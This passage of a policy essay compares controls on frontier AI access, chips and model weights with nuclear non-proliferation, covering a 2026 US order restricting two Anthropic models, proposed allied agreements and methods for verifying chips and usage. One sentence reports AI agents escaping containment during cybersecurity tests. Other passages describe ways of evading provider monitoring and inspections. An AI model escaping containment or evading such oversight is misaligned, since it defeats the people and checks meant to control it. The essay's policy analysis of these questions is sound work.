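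Private companies do most of the checking, with sellers questioning data centres and data centres questioning their customers. BIS now requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American companies operating there are exempt if they file monthly reports on which chips they received and where the chips are. Malaysia has announced that it will make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, but the BIS rule does not depend on a pledge from any of these governments.

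BIS can punish violations by imposing fines and cutting off future exports. In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-making equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million for shipping machines to a Chinese company without a licence. That was twice the value of the goods, the most the law allowed. A fine that large should make sellers careful, but it does not bring the machines back. The Commerce Department may also restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion.

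Data centre owners have a complaint like India's over Tarapur, since the United States has attached a new condition to equipment they already have. BIS replies that the ban has applied since 2023. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that providing computing capacity fell outside its export rules, which is hard to reconcile with that reply. BIS had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests it doubted that it already had that power.

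The same rule formally deleted the Biden framework, including its control on model weights. By then the Commerce Department had tried another way of restricting models.

### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations that defend computer systems, through its Project Glasswing programme. Customers used both versions through hosted access.

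Three days later Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* said that another company claimed it had bypassed the safeguards, and that the administration had failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The official wanted the models locked down until the government had strengthened its defences.

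The order took effect at once, and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so that evening the company shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the government had given only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, which exposed no capabilities that other public models lacked. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted this done through a clear process set out in law.

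The letter relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on an export rule covering goods that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the use of both unprecedented. Commerce had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or code, as a controlled technology, and for years it had advised companies that using cloud software from abroad was not an export. The risk from Chinese or Russian intelligence services also does not obviously justify a ban on Canadians. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers.

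The government lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, quotes Lutnick's finding that "appropriate safeguards" were in place. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations.

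In return, Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for current and future models, and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports these terms from a letter in which Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke the terms or circumstances changed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the company will give government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards. For Fable 5, Anthropic trained an extra filter, which government researchers tested.

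The supplier's own government obtained the pledge from the supplier, while foreign customers and their governments promised nothing new. The check covered the model and its safeguards, and no outside inspector looked at how anyone abroad used the model. Anthropic cut off its users within hours, which is faster than any remedy a nuclear supplier has. Canada, for example, could not switch off the CIRUS reactor. But the cutoff was indiscriminate, because the company could not separate the people the government was worried about from everyone else.

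### Who counts as a trusted partner?

The letter drew no distinction between China and America's allies. When G7 leaders met in Évian, France, a few days later, President Emmanuel Macron called for wider access to Mythos. Diplomats told Reuters that several delegations had discussed an exemption for "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, with Lutnick at the opening dinner (*G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*, 2026).

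The talks don't appear to have produced a public agreement. The exemption of 26 June used the same phrase, but the approval announced that day covered American organisations that run or protect critical infrastructure. After the controls ended, Anthropic resumed its plan to offer Mythos to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, in coordination with the US government. On 1 July the European Commission was still asking to be included. A country seeking a 123 agreement can read the nine criteria in advance, but no government has published criteria that an ally could meet to get access to AI, conditions it would have to accept, or a way to appeal against a refusal.

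The American security case is strongest for Mythos, which by Anthropic's account finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. A hostile intelligence service could pose as a customer in a friendly country, and an ally's promise would offer little protection if nobody checked the users. On the day the controls ended, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. These concerns are a reasonable argument for vetting Mythos users. The argument is weaker for Fable 5 because, according to Anthropic, the government's own testers found its safeguards extremely strong.

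The allies' complaint is partly about their own security. A model that finds flaws can help a bank or power company fix them before an attacker uses them, and in mid-June no European bank had access to Mythos. The allies also object to how Washington decided. Some European lawmakers said Washington had shown that it held a "kill switch". Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, told Axios that trusted partners should help set such controls, "rather than having something that gets imposed".

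Cutting off access without explanation can help push customers towards other suppliers, as the 1974 announcement on reactor fuel did with Brazil. European governments are already paying for large computing centres to train their own models. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* notes that those centres will probably still need American chips, so for now Europe can only partly reduce its dependence.

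### Britain's early access to new models

Britain had a closer arrangement than most allies, based on testing. Its AI Security Institute, a government body set up in 2023, examines advanced models for dangerous abilities, often before their release. It helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the June launch. Under this arrangement the ally checked the companies' models, and the companies cooperated voluntarily.

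In September 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until American officials had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request, according to Business Standard. The stated aim was to make sure that models were secure before companies shared them with partners. The concern is fair, since each outside tester is another place where a model could be leaked or misused. But delay also gives the institute less time to find faults before the public starts using the model. The British government played down the dispute and stressed the two countries' close cooperation.

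The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Neither government has published terms for what Britain may test, how it must protect the models, or what happens if it does not. The American framework for testing new models was still secret two days after the Telegraph's report, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could not tell whether it barred companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If Washington makes the same request again, Britain will have no published text to cite in objecting to it.

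## Choosing what AI capability to share, and on what terms

A supplier of frontier AI can run a model on its own computers and sell access to it, teach the recipient to build models, or choose something in between. Nuclear suppliers have a similar range of options, but the options in AI differ more in how much control the supplier keeps. Anthropic shut off its newest models within hours in June 2026, whereas a copied model is even harder to contain than a centrifuge drawing.

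| What the supplier shares | What the recipient can do | What the supplier can withdraw | What can leak | Nearest nuclear option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Use the model within the provider's limits | Everything, within hours | The model's answers, which a rival can learn from | Fuel supply |
| Weights in a supplier-run data centre abroad | The same, with its data kept in the country | Access, but not the building | The weights, after a break-in or seizure | A sealed plant |
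| Chips | Train or run any model it can obtain | Future chips and support | Chips, through resale, and computing time, through rental | Centrifuges sold without their designs |
| A copy of the weights | Run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards | Only later updates | The whole model | Designs, but ready to use |
| Training know-how | Build new models, if it has the chips | Only later help | Methods, through staff | Full transfer of designs and training |

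Hosted access is more like electricity sold over a cable than nuclear fuel. A reactor can run for a year or more on the fuel already inside it, whereas a hosted model stops at once if the provider cuts off access. Leicht warns in *Import Imperatives* that importing countries cannot stockpile AI capability. The provider can also change a hosted model after selling access to it. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) contrasts this with a fighter aircraft, which stays largely the same after delivery.

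Developers can still copy some of a strong model's capability by collecting its answers and training a weaker model on them, a technique called distillation. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Anthropic has attributed large distillation campaigns to several Chinese companies, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have documented others that used networks of accounts to hide who was behind them. Brookings doubts that distillation fully explains China's progress.

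For countries that are not close allies, the Institute for Progress's *America's AI Exports Program* recommends cloud services run by American companies over sales of hardware alone. A sealed enrichment plant hides only the supplier's technology, but a cloud service can also hide the recipient's data. With confidential computing, a government can use a model on sensitive data that the cloud company cannot see. *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that at least two American companies offered this in countries including Brazil, India and South Africa by April 2026. This should reassure a wary recipient, but it will also make misuse harder for the provider to notice.

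Chips lose their value faster than centrifuges. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that states cannot usefully hoard chips, because new generations make old ones uncompetitive within years or even months. This gives a supplier some leverage over a recipient that wants to stay at the frontier, but much less over one that is content with the models it can already run.

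The nuclear comparison is weakest for model weights. After Khan took the centrifuge designs, Pakistan still had to buy parts and build a plant. Someone who obtains the weights has a finished product and needs only enough chips to run it. Making another copy costs almost nothing. AI know-how is more like nuclear know-how, since engineers need practice and equipment to use it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) therefore proposes securing developers' algorithms and data as well as their weights.

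### The rival source

A country that dislikes a supplier's terms can instead download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights for anyone to use. Nuclear suppliers had no such competition, because nobody offered enrichment plants for free. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which independent evaluators ranked third among all model families on several combined benchmarks, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and an OpenAI model, according to AKE's *China* (2026).

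Lawfare reports that Chinese open-weight models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, rose from under 2% in late 2024 to a majority in 2026. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily and probably care more about price than most, so the figure overstates how far Chinese models have spread. But it shows that many customers find them good enough. ORF Middle East also concludes that they are good enough for most business work.

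Open models limit the conditions a supplier can set. A supplier can attach strict conditions to abilities that the best open model lacks, such as the most advanced search for software flaws, but a recipient has little reason to accept those conditions for ordinary office work.

The supply of free models may also shrink. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including the weights of models above certain thresholds. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists these thresholds as two trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), 10^26 calculations during training, or a place among the world's top ten. According to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, technology that is already public would stay exempt, and exports for open-source development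 could get automatic licences. The controls might therefore make Kimi K3's successors unavailable, though K3 itself will remain available.

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that China's draft export rules cover restricted models deployed abroad but not access over a network. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that Chinese companies could also get automatic licences to run models in facilities they own overseas. Beijing thus treats copies of a model that others control as the main risk. Washington's order of June 2026 went further by restricting the use of models that had never left their provider.

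### What would "peaceful use" mean?

A nuclear pledge can be short because a bomb is easy to recognise, but an AI model has no distinct military form. The model that summarises records for a hospital can also search a power company's software for flaws, and whether that search is defence or attack depends on who asked for it and what they do with the result. The same few companies sell to both civilian customers and armed forces. According to Chicago Policy Review, the Pentagon has awarded four American developers contracts worth up to $200 million each.

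A ban on all military use, copied from a 123 agreement, would exclude much of what allies want. The G7 governments that asked for access to Mythos wanted stronger cyber defences against rivals such as China, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, from the British defence institute RUSI, proposes a partnership between Britain and Canada to speed up industrial and military use of AI.

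Article II of the NPT is a better model, because it bans nuclear explosives but not other military uses of nuclear technology. An AI pledge could similarly name a few forbidden acts, such as helping to make biological weapons or attacking another country's hospitals and power grids. The pledge would be narrower than the word "peaceful" suggests, but an ally could keep it while still using AI in its armed forces.

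Even a sincere recipient might break a peaceful-use pledge by accident. In the summer of 2026, four American developers disclosed that their AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had escaped containment during cybersecurity tests, according to CNAS. Unlike uranium, an AI system could break into another country's network while its owner is trying to keep the pledge. An AI agreement therefore has to specify who is responsible when a system does something nobody asked for.

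### Banned uses, banned users or capability limits

Banning certain uses is the option closest to the nuclear pledge, and it doesn't restrict the ordinary work of hospitals and banks. A provider that hosts the model can enforce part of such a ban by refusing dangerous requests. But the provider often sees only part of a user's work, and an attacker can split a task into requests that look harmless. The ban's wording could also lead to disputes like India's with its nuclear suppliers, because a government could describe an intrusion as defensive.

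Banning users is simpler to write into a contract, and it suits chips, which have a buyer and a delivery address. It works less well for hosted models, as Anthropic found in June when it could not reliably tell which of its customers were foreign. A list of approved organisations is easier to manage than a ban on whole nationalities, but it does not restrain the users it approves.

A capability limit restricts what the supplier provides, much as a 5% cap restricts an enrichment plant. The supplier might offer one country the full model and another a version that is worse at finding software flaws. But nobody has found a line as clear as 20% enrichment. Developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, so Belfield favours using the amount of computing as a stand-in for capability. This makes a rule easy to apply, but a more efficient developer can build a dangerous model below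 the threshold. Under China's top-ten test, a model can drop off the list without becoming safer. A version that cannot find software flaws is also of little use to a bank that wants to fix them.

Hatz and her co-author suggest a version based on tests. Under "if-then commitments", development continues unless an evaluation finds a dangerous ability that the parties named in advance. This ties the limit to the danger, provided the tests are good enough to detect it.

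The right choice depends on whether the supplier shares hosted access or the model's weights. With hosted access, the supplier can limit the model's capabilities, refuse requests and remove users. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) recommends this approach, calling for controls on computing, on queries and on who may use frontier systems. Once the supplier hands over the weights, it can no longer refuse requests or remove users. Only the capability limit remains, and the recipient may be able to train the missing ability back in.

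### Chips for Peace and its successors

In July 2024 Cullen O'Keefe, who had previously worked at OpenAI, proposed a bargain loosely inspired by the NPT and the IAEA. Under the plan set out by O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, the United States, its democratic allies and most other willing states would make three commitments:

- **Safety regulation:** each member would hold frontier AI on its territory to common standards, aimed only at catastrophic risks.
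- **Benefit-sharing:** the states that gain most would help the others, especially poorer ones, through subsidised access to models, reserved computing capacity, training or cash.
- **Non-proliferation:** members would jointly keep high-risk systems from outsiders through export controls on chips and possibly on cloud computing and dangerous weights.

An international body would write the standards and members would put them into law. Experts and fellow members would check compliance, and a state that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of chips and software. O'Keefe saw that this penalty was weak because a member could leave and keep the chips and weights it had received, so he wanted benefits that would help a member but end if it left. Hosted access best meets that requirement, although he did not single it out.

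Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, divided a similar plan between two institutions. Like the IAEA, an International AI Agency would set standards, monitor compliance and promote access. A Secure Chips Agreement would copy Article III of the NPT by forbidding members to export large numbers of advanced chips to any state the agency had not found compliant. He thought the chip supply chain would make these export controls practical, because many of its steps depend on one to three companies, while the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists have between six and 59 manufacturers each. He also foresaw smuggling, resentment of a two-tier system and tension with China.

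In both plans, a state's main promise is about how it regulates AI developers, not what it uses AI for. A country with no large developers or data centres would give up very little, while one that hosted huge clusters would have to open them to scrutiny. Belfield expected Saudi Arabia and the UAE to resent such limits, but they got chips through bilateral deals that mainly require protection against diversion to China. The United States has also begun licensing some advanced chips for China itself. A common rule for exporters needs the leading exporter's support, and Washington has preferred to bargain with one country at a time.

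*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes stricter terms for access. A coalition led by the United States and China would halt dangerous advances, while everyone could keep using current, safe applications. Recipients would give up little that they have today, but the two leading powers would have to stop a race each hopes to win.

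Other plans aim to reduce recipients' interest in building frontier systems. CNAS (2025) recommends developing useful applications and giving partners access to them, so that fewer would want their own frontier computing. Fuel guarantees follow the same reasoning and have the same limit, because some governments want independence more than the product. Uppsala University (2026) proposes that mid-sized economies pool computing power, energy, talent and data to build competitive models, and share the costs, access and main decisions. This resembles Urenco, except that the partners would start without frontier technology of their own.

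### Is non-proliferation the wrong model?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the early years of a new technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Many stress the differences between the two technologies. AI is mostly software, private companies lead its development, it changes quickly, and governments do not agree on its dangers as they did on nuclear dangers after Hiroshima.

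AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) uses these differences to make the strongest case against the model. It describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that nobody else can get without them. Uranium and plutonium met that condition, but chips meet it only partly and temporarily, because people smuggle them, China is learning to make them, and better algorithms reduce the need for them. AI's value also increases gradually with its capability, whereas even one crude bomb changes a country's position. If a slightly older open model is good enough for most business, crime and military work, denying someone the newest one achieves little. The article favors strengthening existing bodies that set standards for fields such as aviation and medicine.

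Belfield had already answered part of this by arguing that, although a finished model is intangible, training one takes expensive equipment and enormous amounts of electricity, which inspectors can find. This is a good argument about making frontier models, but it is a poor one about copying them. Hatz argues instead that nuclear history can be useful without a close likeness to AI, because it supplies concepts, shows which past mistakes to avoid and makes it possible to discuss ambitious ideas. For example, the Soviet Union rejected an early American plan for international control, and one of the works she reviews concludes from this that rivals will not accept a scheme that locks in one country's lead.

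Her answer defends the study of nuclear history more than it defends any particular treaty. *The Coalition*, from MIRI, the research institute behind the proposed superintelligence agreement, similarly concedes that non-proliferation is a useful precedent for parts of the plan but an unsatisfactory analogy for the whole.

The cartel argument is persuasive against a worldwide regime that promises to keep AI capability from spreading, but much weaker against a contract for hosted access. Under such a contract, the supplier has control because it runs the model, so it doesn't need a monopoly on any raw material. Its model only has to be enough better than the free alternatives to make the conditions worth accepting. That lead could disappear within months, so the conditions should not depend on it lasting.

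### Terms that allies have asked for

The "trusted partners" access discussed at the G7 in June 2026 would come with American conditions on use and oversight, according to Al Majalla. Several writers proposed, before and after the summit, what allies should get in return.

Chicago Policy Review proposes that the United States specify what determines each ally's level of access, when Washington may restrict it and what protects the ally from a sudden cut-off. Allies with the best access would commit to common cybersecurity standards, incident reporting, controls on end users and limits on passing the technology on. The rules would treat hosted models separately from model weights and reserve revocation for emergencies.

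Leicht considers the bargain from the buyer's side. He thinks ordinary subscriptions are too unstable for something a whole economy may depend on, and favours government-backed agreements that cover both public services and private companies. In his view, a buyer can guard against rising prices by making it easy to switch models, and against rationing by using data centres in several countries. It cannot fully guard against a complete cut-off, but it can keep secure computing at home for vital services and support a less advanced developer in a friendly country as a fallback.

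The American export proposals offer less certainty. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (2026), which Leicht co-wrote, recommends coordination, diplomacy and financing to win over treaty allies and important countries in the Global South. CNAS would reserve closed frontier models for trusted markets and offer carefully tested open-weight models where governments insist on local control.

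Washington may also want exclusivity. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, which tells governments they cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. Reuters could not establish whether the letter would be sent. Such a term might stop allies from building the fallback that would make dependence on American models tolerable, so they would be wise to refuse it.

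### An outline agreement

The outline below is for an agreement between a supplier government and an ally that wants hosted access to a model with strong cyber abilities. A licence or contract would also have to bind the developer, since it runs the model. Because AI changes so fast, a two-year term suits it better than the thirty years of many 123 agreements.

| Clause | Possible term | Nuclear precedent |
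|---|---|---|
| What is shared | Hosted use of named models, including from supplier-run data centres in the ally's country; no weights or training methods | Sealed plants, and the ban on sharing secret data in the US–Saudi agreement |
| Pledge | No help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons; no attacks on civilian infrastructure; cyber defence allowed | Article II of the NPT, which also bans specific weapons and not all military use |
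| Approved users | The ally vets organisations; the supplier may object within a fixed time | Security clearances under the Treaty of Cardiff |
| Capability levels | Joint tests decide which users may have each new model | Partial: the US–Saudi study required before enrichment above 5%, though AI has no fixed physical scale |
| Onward transfer | No resale of access, and no training of rival models on the answers | The fifth and ninth criteria of Section 123, on retransfer and on products of shared technology |
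| Incidents | Each side promptly reports theft, misuse or an agent acting outside its instructions | The Treaty of Cardiff for leaks; none for a technology that acts by itself |
| Changes to the model | Notice before the provider removes or weakens an ability the ally relies on | None, because a delivered reactor does not change at the supplier's command |
| Suspension | Only for listed causes, with written reasons, and limited to the users concerned where possible | The US–Japan agreement, which allows suspension of consent only in exceptional cases |
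| Continuity | A fallback model on computers the ally controls, for hospitals and other vital services | Partial: the IAEA fuel bank, but the supplier cannot take the fallback back |
| Equal treatment | Talks if a comparable ally gets better terms | The UAE's clause on its neighbours' agreements |
| Renewal | Expiry after two years unless both sides agree to continue | The two-year permission for Japan's Tokai plant in 1977 |

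## Checking and enforcing a pledge about AI

Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium. An inspector checking a pledge about AI could count chips, the calculations they perform, and the requests customers send to a hosted model, but copies of a model's weights are much harder to count.

There is no IAEA for AI, so the job of checking American chips falls to BIS, which has too little money and outdated technology, according to Avellar and Grunewald's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald do not expect this to be enough. They favour checks that exporters or accredited private auditors could carry out, although no accreditation scheme exists yet.

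The table draws on their ratings and on those in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 technical mechanisms.

| Check | What it would show | Maturity in 2026 | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Which chips a partner should have | In use for some approved data centres | The size of the partner's computing stock |
| Location check | Roughly where a working chip is | Prototype; Nvidia is developing a version | A broad area |
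| Data-centre inspection | Whether the listed chips are there | In use, but costly | The site's layout and equipment |
| Training records | How much computing each customer used | Billing data exist; regular outside audits do not | Customers' identities and the scale of their projects |
| Usage logs | What people asked a hosted model to do | Providers watch for misuse; no agreed outside access | Potentially everything that users type |
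| Features built into chips | Whether a chip has exceeded its permitted work | Mostly research | Ideally only a total |

### Chips and where they are

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in a reprocessing plant, because each has a serial number and inspectors can count them exactly. But it is hard to know how many chips a site should have. BIS has licence applications and export filings, but these record past shipments, not what a site holds today. One class of approved data centre must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald suggest extending such records and creating a central registry of chips and their owners.

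*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research institute Epoch AI linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million or so frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. But an inspector cannot tell from the owner's name which building the chips are in.

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a server at a known place. The chip identifies itself with a cryptographic key. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within one millisecond can be at most 150 km away. In practice, the method narrows the chip's location to an area tens to hundreds of miles across, according to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*. It does not show what the chip is computing. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5–12.5 million a year. The check works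 only once the chip is installed and connected to a network, so it cannot track a shipment.

Congress may soon make such checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require location verification on exported chips within 180 days of the act becoming law (TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*). Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December 2026 the last lawmaker whose approval the act needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress has not yet passed that bill.

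Avellar and Grunewald also propose asking owners to send in particular chips, chosen at random, within a day or two. An American embassy or consulate could examine each chip and return it. Nobody uses this method for export controls yet, but it would spare the owner a visit from inspectors.

### Inside the data centre

On a visit, inspectors can compare serial numbers with the records and confirm that the equipment works. Avellar and Grunewald rate such visits as highly effective but invasive, and too expensive to use everywhere. Live video is cheaper but less reliable.

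Inspectors can be deceived even when they visit in person. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China, and alleged that the scheme included deceiving inspectors. The chips were worth billions of dollars, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Inspectors therefore need shipping records and location data as well as what the owner shows them.

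Undeclared data centres, like undeclared enrichment plants, have to be detected before they can be inspected. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites and other methods can mostly detect sites with computing power equal to at least 10,000 H100 chips, which corresponds to about 10 megawatts of electricity use. Smaller sites are much harder to detect. They acknowledge that this threshold comes from a single study and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They also can't rule out that larger sites could go undetected if their owners try to hide them.

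### Training records and usage logs

Cloud computing companies already record which chips each customer used and for how long, for billing. An auditor can use those records to calculate how many operations a customer ran by multiplying the chip's top speed, the share of that speed used, the running time and the number of chips. Avellar and Grunewald propose that these companies report each customer's total twice a year.

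The total shows the size of a project but not its purpose. Ansari describes software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but researchers have not systematically tested it on customers trying to mislead it. One company's records also don't cover a customer's work elsewhere. Existing rules in Europe rely on developers' own figures for training, with no independent technical check, as did former rules in the United States.

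Rival governments would want evidence that did not depend on the other side's equipment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording evidence of the data that passes between a data centre and the outside world, without either side having to trust the other's processors. Inspectors would still need other tools to establish from this raw evidence what the computers had done.

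Billing records show who used a hosted model and how much, but only the content of the requests can show that someone sought help with a weapon. Logs of those requests are therefore the most direct evidence of a forbidden use. They are also the most intrusive, since they could include patients' records or a ministry's plans, and a government might reasonably refuse to let a foreign company's staff read them. As a compromise, software could flag suspicious requests and a jointly chosen auditor could read only those, though the auditor would miss any misuse the software failed to flag.

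### Checks built into chips

CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes two chip features that would enforce a limit as well as report on it. With offline licensing, a chip slows down or stops after a set amount of work until its owner gets a new licence. A limit on the connections between chips would let a customer run models but not join enough chips together to train a frontier one.

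Nvidia's H100 chip can already count its operations, but Nvidia designed the counters to find faults, not to police a treaty. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions of such features would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work began now, they would be common by about 2032 to 2034. Ansari therefore finds that the checks a treaty would need most are the least mature. The survey recommends designs that reveal tampering, as IAEA seals do, because no design is likely to make tampering impossible.

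A well-designed feature could report a total without revealing the data or the model, but the recipient would still have to trust that the chip had no hidden functions. CNAS mentions the Clipper chip, an American encryption device with a built-in way for officials to read private messages. Offline licensing would also give the supplier something close to a right of return that works in practice, so a recipient might feel that it had rented its chips rather than bought them. In exchange, the rebuilding.tech proposal would let buyers import more chips without a licence if the chips have approved security features.

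### When 1% of the chips go missing

Suppose a partner holds 100,000 chips, each able to do 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of an H100. Inspectors cannot account for 1% of them. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that the missing ones achieve 40% of their top speed. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, they could perform:

1,000 chips × 10^15 operations a second × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10^24 operations

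That is three times the limit of 10^24 operations per training run in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 treaty proposal. It is less than 1% of the computing used to train Grok 4, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known training run. Developers rarely publish figures for newer models. In a forum post, *model size scaling in 2023 2031*, Vladimir Nesov uses the available hardware to estimate 1.3 × 10^27 operations for a 2026 frontier model, "probably Mythos 5".

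| Yardstick | Operations | Time the 1,000 missing chips would need |
|---|---|---|
| Ban in the 2025 treaty proposal | 10^24 | 29 days |
| DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 | About 4 × 10^24 | Four months |
| Grok 4 | About 5 × 10^26 | 40 years |
| Nesov's estimate for a 2026 frontier model | About 1.3 × 10^27 | 100 years |

Someone could therefore use the missing chips to break the treaty within a month, but not to train anything close to a 2026 frontier model. Whether a 1% gap matters depends on where negotiators set the limit, and there is little agreement on that. Koopmanschap and Barten list other proposals that would ban training above 10^25 or 10^27 operations. With the limit at 10^24, about 320 chips would be enough to exceed it in 90 days, so inspectors would have to account for the stock to within 0.3%.

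Inspectors should be able to notice if 1,000 chips were missing from a stock of 100,000. If they had a complete list and asked to see 300 chips picked at random, they would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one that was missing. Ordinary breakdowns would not explain a gap that large. One American supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45% of such chips a year, which would be about 110 in 90 days for a stock of this size.

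Finding the chips would be much harder, because a site with 1,000 of them is well below the size that outsiders can reliably detect. A limit on training also does not cover harm done by running a copied frontier model. Running a finished model takes far less computing than training one, so 1,000 chips would probably be plenty.

### Why a fixed limit ages

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. If the amount needed for a given ability halves every year, a model that once took 8 × 10^24 operations would take 10^24 after three years, and the treaty would no longer ban it. In the example above, 125 missing chips could then do what had taken 1,000.

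Negotiators could lower the limit to keep up, but they would have to find smaller and smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking new chips to stay workable for longer than searching for hidden sites, because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips.

A high limit also becomes outdated as the largest training runs grow. The computing they use has increased about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. The first model above 10^26 operations appeared in February 2025, and Epoch AI projects about 30 by early 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. An inspectorate set up to examine a handful of exceptional models would soon have a large backlog.

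*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that experts revise the limit regularly, lowering it when a new model matches an older one's test results with less computing. This is sensible, but each revision could forbid something a partner was already doing, as the American law of 1978 did to India. A partner would therefore want the original agreement to set out how the limit would be revised.

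Computing power is an imperfect measure of a model's ability. Grok 4's developer trained it on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed comparing models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a researcher at the evaluation group METR who prefers it to computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration in AI seems to come from efficiency. But perplexity leaves out the later stages of training, and different developers' scores are hard to compare. Inspectors would also need access to the model itself, which a developer may guard more closely than records of its electricity use.

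### Three ways to break the pledge

If officials at an approved ministry used a hosted model to attack another country's power grid, the provider would have a good chance of noticing, because every request passes through its computers. It might not recognise each request as part of an attack, though. It could close the account immediately, but it couldn't repair the grid or take back what the officials had learned.

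If chips are diverted, a good registry and regular checks should show within weeks or months that they are missing. The supplier can then stop further sales. To recover the chips, it would need help from the government of the country where they ended up, and someone could be using them in the meantime.

Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing. The owner may notice signs of a break-in or recognise the model when it turns up elsewhere, but may never find out. Once the copy has spread, nobody can be sure of deleting every version. The supplier can refuse to provide updates, and controls on chips may limit who can run the model well. CNAS says research into secure chips could also help protect weights from theft. These measures are all more effective before a copy is made.

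A supplier can rely on monitoring and suspension for hosted models if it can tolerate the harm a user might do before the supplier notices. Before selling more chips, it should count those it has already sold. A promise and a later penalty are poor protection for the weights of a model it considers dangerous, so it should keep those weights on computers it controls and have someone test the computers' security.

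### What cutting off access teaches

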